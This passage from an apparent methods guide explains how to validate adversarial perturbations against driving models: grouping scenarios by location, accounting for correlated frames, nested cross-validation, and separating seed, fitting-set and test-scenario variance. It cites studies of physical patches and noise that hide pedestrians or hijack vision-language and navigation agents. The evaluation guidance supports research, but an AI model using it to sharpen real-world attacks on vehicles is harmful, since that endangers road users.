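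This estimate measures how well a method of making perturbations works on average, because each fold fits a different perturbation. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved a version of this for ordinary linear regression, where cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many datasets of the same kind more accurately than it estimates the error of the one model fitted to the data at hand. Measuring how well a particular perturbation works requires extra scenarios that were not used in any fit.

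Roberts and colleagues say a final model can be made either by refitting it to all the data or by keeping the models from all the folds and averaging their predictions. Only refitting suits a printed patch, because a billboard can't show every fold's patch at once. The researchers expect the refitted model to do somewhat better than the cross-validation suggests, because it is fitted to more data.

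### Choosing what to leave out together

In the elk study, the researchers also tried folds in which animals from different folds never shared a home range. Performance did not fall further, so leaving out individual animals was enough. A driving study could similarly leave out logs, then streets, then whole towns, and see where the held-out effect stops falling.

The right group to hold out also depends on the claim. Roberts and colleagues advise leaving out whole herds if the model must predict the behaviour of a new herd, but say random folds may be fair if it only has to predict for the same animals. By the same reasoning, a claim that an attack works on one billboard needs evidence from new drives toward that billboard, while a claim about driving in general needs evidence from new places.

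| Claim about the perturbation | Leave out together | What fitting and test scenarios may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Works on new approaches to the same place | Each approach | The street and the object that carries the perturbation |
| Works on new drives in the same area | Each driving log | Streets and buildings, where routes overlap |
| Works on new streets in the same city | Each separate district | Road markings, building styles and climate |
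| Works in new cities | Each city or simulated town | The camera or the simulator |
| Works in new weather | Each weather condition | Streets, unless these change too |

Leaving out whole logs is not enough if several were recorded on the same street. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja and colleagues (2023) measured this overlap in nuScenes and a similar dataset, Argoverse 2. The official splits never divide a log between sets, but 79% of nuScenes validation samples and 86% of its test samples were within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures were 45% and 42%.

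They then redrew the splits by location and retrained several models that map the road from camera images. MapTRv2's mean average precision fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. Under the official split, another model had correctly drawn a branch in the road that was not visible in any of its input images. Such models had evidently learned to recognise places and reproduce their maps.

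A fixed perturbation cannot memorise a map, so overlap in location between the fitting and test scenarios probably inflates its results less than those of a model that can. No one seems to have measured the difference, and until someone does, it is safer to separate the scenarios by location.

*PhysPatch* (2025), a study of patches against vision-language models, used only the first frame of each nuScenes clip, which gave 992 images. This avoids counting neighbouring frames as separate evidence, but the 1,000 clips cover only about five square kilometres, so many of the images must still show the same streets.

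Cross-validation supports claims only about the kinds of variation that the held-out groups cover. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) tested a driving model in CARLA towns where the model had not trained, always at clear noon and with no other traffic, and limits its conclusions to those conditions. A perturbation study with the same design could claim transfer to new towns, but not to rain or busy streets.

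Large groups can also make a test harder than intended. If only one of ten scenarios is in the rain, leaving it out means that a perturbation fitted only in dry weather is tested in rain. That is the right test for a claim about unfamiliar weather. For any other claim, Roberts and colleagues recommend spreading the conditions over the folds so that the fitting data always includes them. This is impossible with a single rainy scenario, so its result is best reported separately.

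### A thousand frames from ten scenarios

Suppose a perturbation succeeds on 60% of 1,000 held-out frames, 100 from each of ten scenarios. If the frames were independent, the standard error of that rate would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 percentage points. But frames from one scenario tend to succeed or fail together. The earlier formula for correlated frames allows for this by dividing the number of frames by the design effect,

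D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is again the number of frames per scenario and ρ the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.5, then D is 50.5, and the 1,000 frames are worth only about 20 independent ones. The standard error becomes

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 19.8) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 points. A rough 95% interval for the success rate then runs from 38% to 82%, instead of from 57% to 63%.

Recording more frames per scenario hardly reduces the standard error. At this correlation, ten scenarios can never provide more information than 20 independent frames, however long they last. Using only ten frames per scenario would raise the standard error from 11.0 to 11.5 points, while doubling the number of scenarios would lower it to 7.8. Reducing it to five points would take about 49 scenarios.

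Losses of this size are plausible outside driving too. In an example from the documentation of BORG, a software package that checks validation designs, 1,000 closely spaced measurements of a landscape contain about as much information as 100 independent ones.

*Dynamic Deception* (2026) fitted a patch for pedestrians' T-shirts using 1,517 CARLA images from 28 scenarios in five towns, an average of 54 images per scenario. With the same assumed correlation, they would carry about as much information as 55 independent images. Cross-validation that leaves out whole towns would have only five groups.

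It is simpler to calculate one success rate per scenario and treat those rates as the data, which removes the need to guess ρ. If the ten rates were 100, 95, 90, 85, 75, 60, 45, 30, 15 and 5%, their average would be 60% and their standard deviation 34.6 points. Dividing the standard deviation by √10 gives a standard error of 10.9 points, almost the same as before.

Both calculations assume one finished perturbation and ten new scenarios. In cross-validation, each scenario also helps to fit the perturbations tested on the others, so the ten results are not independent. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of a k-fold result is unbiased for every kind of data. In the 2003 conference version, they warned that simple estimates can be far too small.

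Bates and colleagues give an example with 90 observations and 1,000 variables. Fitting a perturbation is similar because it also involves far more adjustable values than data. In their example, confidence intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and they needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. The factor may be different for perturbations, but a factor of 1.6 would raise a standard error of 11 points to about 18.

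### Leave-one-out or fewer folds

With only ten scenarios, the number of folds makes a large difference to what each fit can use.

| Design | Fits | Fitting scenarios per fit | Scenarios that any two fits share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Five folds | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Two folds | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Roberts and colleagues recommend making each group its own fold where computing time allows, because this leaves the most data for fitting. They consider the common advice to use five to ten folds better suited to random splits. Their argument is especially strong for perturbations, whose effect on new images usually grows with the number of fitting images. With ten scenarios, using two folds would test perturbations fitted to only five scenarios, which could work much less well than perturbations fitted to nine.

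However, any two leave-one-out fits share eight of their nine scenarios, so the perturbations may look and perform alike even if nine entirely different scenarios would have produced a different result. Each perturbation is also tested on only one scenario, so if it fails, the researcher can't tell whether the perturbation is weak or the scenario is hard to attack.

With ten scenarios, five-fold cross-validation needs half as many fits as leave-one-out and tests each perturbation on two scenarios. The researcher can also repeat it with different pairs, since ten scenarios can form 45 pairs. Leave-one-out is probably better for estimating the average effect, and repeated five-fold cross-validation for seeing how much the choice of fitting scenarios matters. If a single fit takes days, five folds without repeats are still much better than one fixed split.

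Some existing designs are already close to cross-validation. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trained a driving agent on eight of the ten routes for each type of traffic scenario and tested it on the other two. Holding out a different pair each time would have taken five training runs instead of one and covered all ten routes in testing.

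Lilja and colleagues held out different places in each fold, but they did not test adversarial attacks. The table gives the mean average precision of two mapping models on each fold.

| Places left out | MapTRv2 | StreamMapNet |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, Queenstown and Holland Village | 21.8 | 19.3 |
| nuScenes, One-north | 20.9 | 23.2 |
| Argoverse 2, four smaller cities | 40.5 | 42.3 |
| Argoverse 2, Pittsburgh | 48.8 | 50.1 |
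| Argoverse 2, Miami | 47.2 | 47.4 |

On nuScenes, the better model depends on which districts of Singapore are left out of training, and the two averages are almost equal. On Argoverse 2, scores vary by about eight points between folds, but StreamMapNet is slightly ahead in all three. Comparing two methods on the same folds can therefore reveal a consistent difference that is much smaller than the variation between places. A study of perturbations could likewise compare a fitted pattern with a random one on the same folds.

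### Settings chosen without the test scenarios

Choices such as how large to make a perturbation, how long to run the search and which version to keep must not depend on the test scenarios. Lilja and colleagues give the same warning about model settings.

The resulting bias can be large when there are few scenarios. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and each measured success rate has an independent random error of 11 points. The highest measured rate will be about 17 points too high on average. The real bias would be smaller, because all ten settings are tested on the same scenarios and share some of the error.

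*Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* (2024), a study of agents that follow natural-language directions through buildings, used the same validation episodes to choose which version of an attack to keep and to measure its success. The paper acknowledges that this probably makes the measured success too high.

Nested cross-validation avoids the bias by using two loops. The outer loop leaves out a fold for testing. The inner loop runs a separate cross-validation on the remaining scenarios to choose the settings, and the researcher then refits the perturbation with those settings and tests it on the outer fold. With ten scenarios, five outer folds, four inner folds and three candidate settings, this takes

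5 × (3 × 4 + 1) = 65 fits,

compared with five if the settings are fixed in advance. (Bates and colleagues use the same name for something else, a procedure for estimating how uncertain a cross-validation result is.)

An option that takes less computation is to set aside a few scenarios just for choosing settings. *BadPart* (2024), which attacked models that estimate depth or motion, fitted its patches to 100 scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, used five others for validation and tested on a separate set. Five scenes are too few to choose reliably between similar settings, but a poor choice does not bias the final test.

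The same rule applies to any helper network used in the fitting. The truck study's drawing network had been trained on the test places, whereas Suryanto and colleagues trained theirs only in the town where they fitted the pattern. A study that rotated the towns would have to retrain any such network for each fold.

### Seeds, fitting scenarios and test scenarios

A held-out result can vary with the random seed, the fitting scenarios and the test scenarios, some of which may be easier to attack than others. A single "±" beside an average often covers only one of these sources of variation.

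*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tested one driving agent in five kinds of simulated traffic. The agent's crash rate ranged from 0.13 to 0.31 across the five kinds, while the spread over five seeds was only about 0.02 in each. The paper reports an average of 0.225 ± 0.021. The 0.021 matches the average of the five seed spreads, so it leaves out the variation between kinds of traffic, whose standard deviation is about 0.07. It therefore greatly understates the uncertainty about the crash rate in a sixth kind of traffic.

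Variation between places can be larger still. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained a driving agent in one CARLA town and tested it in four others. The agent's average speed at collision was 1.6 km/h in one town, 11.0 in another and 3.6 in each of the other two, so the overall average of 4.9 is a poor estimate for any single town.

Each source of variation needs its own comparison:

- To measure the effect of seeds, repeat the fit on the same scenarios with different starting patterns, and test every result on the same held-out scenarios.
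- To measure the effect of the fitting scenarios, draw several different fitting sets and keep the test set fixed.
- To measure the effect of the test scenarios, take one finished perturbation and compare its results across scenarios.

Suppose a study draws F fitting sets independently, runs R seeds on each, and tests every perturbation on the same T scenarios. If the three sources simply add up, the variance of the overall average is roughly

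A/F + B/(F × R) + C/T,

where A, B and C are the variances due to fitting sets, seeds and test scenarios. Take invented standard deviations of 10, 5 and 30 points, with five fitting sets, three seeds and ten test scenarios. The standard error is 10.6 points. Tripling the number of seeds lowers it only to 10.5, but doubling the number of test scenarios lowers it to 8.2.

Several seeds per fold are still worth running, as the neural-rendering study showed, but they cannot make up for having too few scenarios.

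The averages also need baselines measured on the same scenarios. *Fail2Drive* (2026) tests driving models on pairs of CARLA routes, one with an unfamiliar element and one without, and calculates the drop in performance for each pair. A perturbation study can likewise run every held-out scenario with and without the perturbation. Reporting the attack gain for each scenario as well as the average would show whether an average gain of 20 points comes from all the scenarios or only a few.

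Unfitted patterns also belong among the baselines, as the random texture in *Off the Rails* showed. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests plain grey and white patches and a random-noise patch. Because random patterns need no fitting, a cross-validation study can test several in every fold.

### How the effect grows with more scenarios

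Cross-validation with nine fitting scenarios measures only how well a perturbation fitted to nine scenarios works in unseen ones. Finding out whether 20 would be much better requires plotting the held-out effect against the number of fitting scenarios.

In the closest published example in driving, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues measured the size of their fitting set in images rather than scenarios. They attacked a network that labels each pixel of a street image. One attack added the same faint noise to every image to make the network overlook pedestrians. They fitted the noise to between 100 and 1,700 Cityscapes images and tested it on a fixed set of validation images.

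The noise hid nearly all pedestrian pixels in the fitting images, regardless of how many images it was fitted to. In the validation images, it hid more pedestrian pixels as the number of fitting images grew. The success rate on the fitting images therefore did not indicate how well the noise would transfer.

Metzen and colleagues also varied the noise limit, using 1,700 fitting images. The table gives the share of pedestrian pixels hidden.

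| Largest change per pixel value | Fitting images | Validation images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 34% | 6 points |
| 5 | 93% | 81% | 12 points |
| 10 | 100% | 92% | 8 points |
| 20 | 100% | 93% | 7 points |

The weakest noise has the smallest gap only because it had little effect on either the fitting images or the new ones. At a limit of 10, the remaining failures on new images come mostly from overfitting, and more varied fitting images might reduce them. At a limit of 2, the noise was too weak to hide most pedestrians even in the fitting images, so adding more images would not solve the main problem. A curve showing the rates for both fitting and new images can distinguish these two cases.

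They applied the same noise, without refitting it, to CamVid, another set of driving images. It hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels, compared with 92% on the Cityscapes validation images. A second attack, meant to make the network output the same street layout for every image, fell from 91% to 78%. Both attacks thus kept most of their effect on the new dataset. As with other pixel noise, these results may not hold for a printed patch.

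The study used the same validation images throughout and did not report how much the results varied across different draws of 100 images. It also doesn't show whether using more images helped because they covered new streets or simply because there were more of them.

An experiment by Lilja and colleagues suggests that this distinction matters. They gave a mapping model four times as many nuScenes training samples by including frames between the usual ones. This raised mean average precision by up to 24.9 points on the official split but by at most 0.7 on the split by location, so the extra frames helped almost only with places the model had already seen.

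A driving study that varied the number of fitting scenarios could combine the good features of these designs. It would first set aside a fixed group of test scenarios in places that none of the fitting scenarios cover. From the rest, it would draw several random sets of, say, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 scenarios, and fit a perturbation to each set. It would keep the total number of frames equal so that only the variety increases. It would also keep the number of training steps roughly equal, as Lilja and colleagues did when they changed the amount of data, so that small sets don't look worse just because the search stopped sooner.

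The spread between draws can be misleadingly small at the right-hand end of such a curve. If only 20 fitting scenarios are available, any two sets of 16 share at least 12, so their results will look stable partly because the sets overlap so much. With all 20 scenarios, only one draw is possible.

Comparisons between fitting methods should also use fitting sets of more than one size. *Consistent Attack* (2022) fitted noise to recorded runs of simulated robots moving through buildings, using five runs in its main tests. With more runs, one of the three methods it compared became much stronger and overtook the other two. A ranking based on a handful of driving scenarios could also change as more scenarios are added.

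### Scenes the driving model already knows

A scenario that wasn't used to fit the perturbation may still have been used to train the driving model. The model may be more accurate and more confident on that scenario, so a perturbation may have a different effect there than on a street outside the training data. Metzen and colleagues fitted their noise to images from the network's training set and tested it on images used for neither training nor fitting. The gap between their results on the two sets therefore combines the effect of changing the images for the perturbation with the effect of leaving the network's training data.

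The *Hijacking* study tested each attack on three groups of routes through the one building that the attack altered. The first group was used to fit the attack, the second was new to the attack but part of the agent's training data, and the third was new to both. Because each attack was tested only in that building, the study measures transfer to new routes and instructions, not to new places. The same three groups would still work for driving scenarios.

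*BadPart* fitted patches to nuScenes images, used them to attack models trained on KITTI, and concluded that an attacker does not need a model's training images.

The simplest precaution is to record which scenarios the driving model was trained on and report held-out results separately for those scenarios and the rest. This is easy in CARLA, where developers usually state the training towns. It is harder with public recordings, because many of the streets in the official nuScenes validation split also appear in the training split. If every available scenario comes from the model's training data, even a perfectly grouped cross-validation measures only how well the perturbation transfers to other streets in that data.
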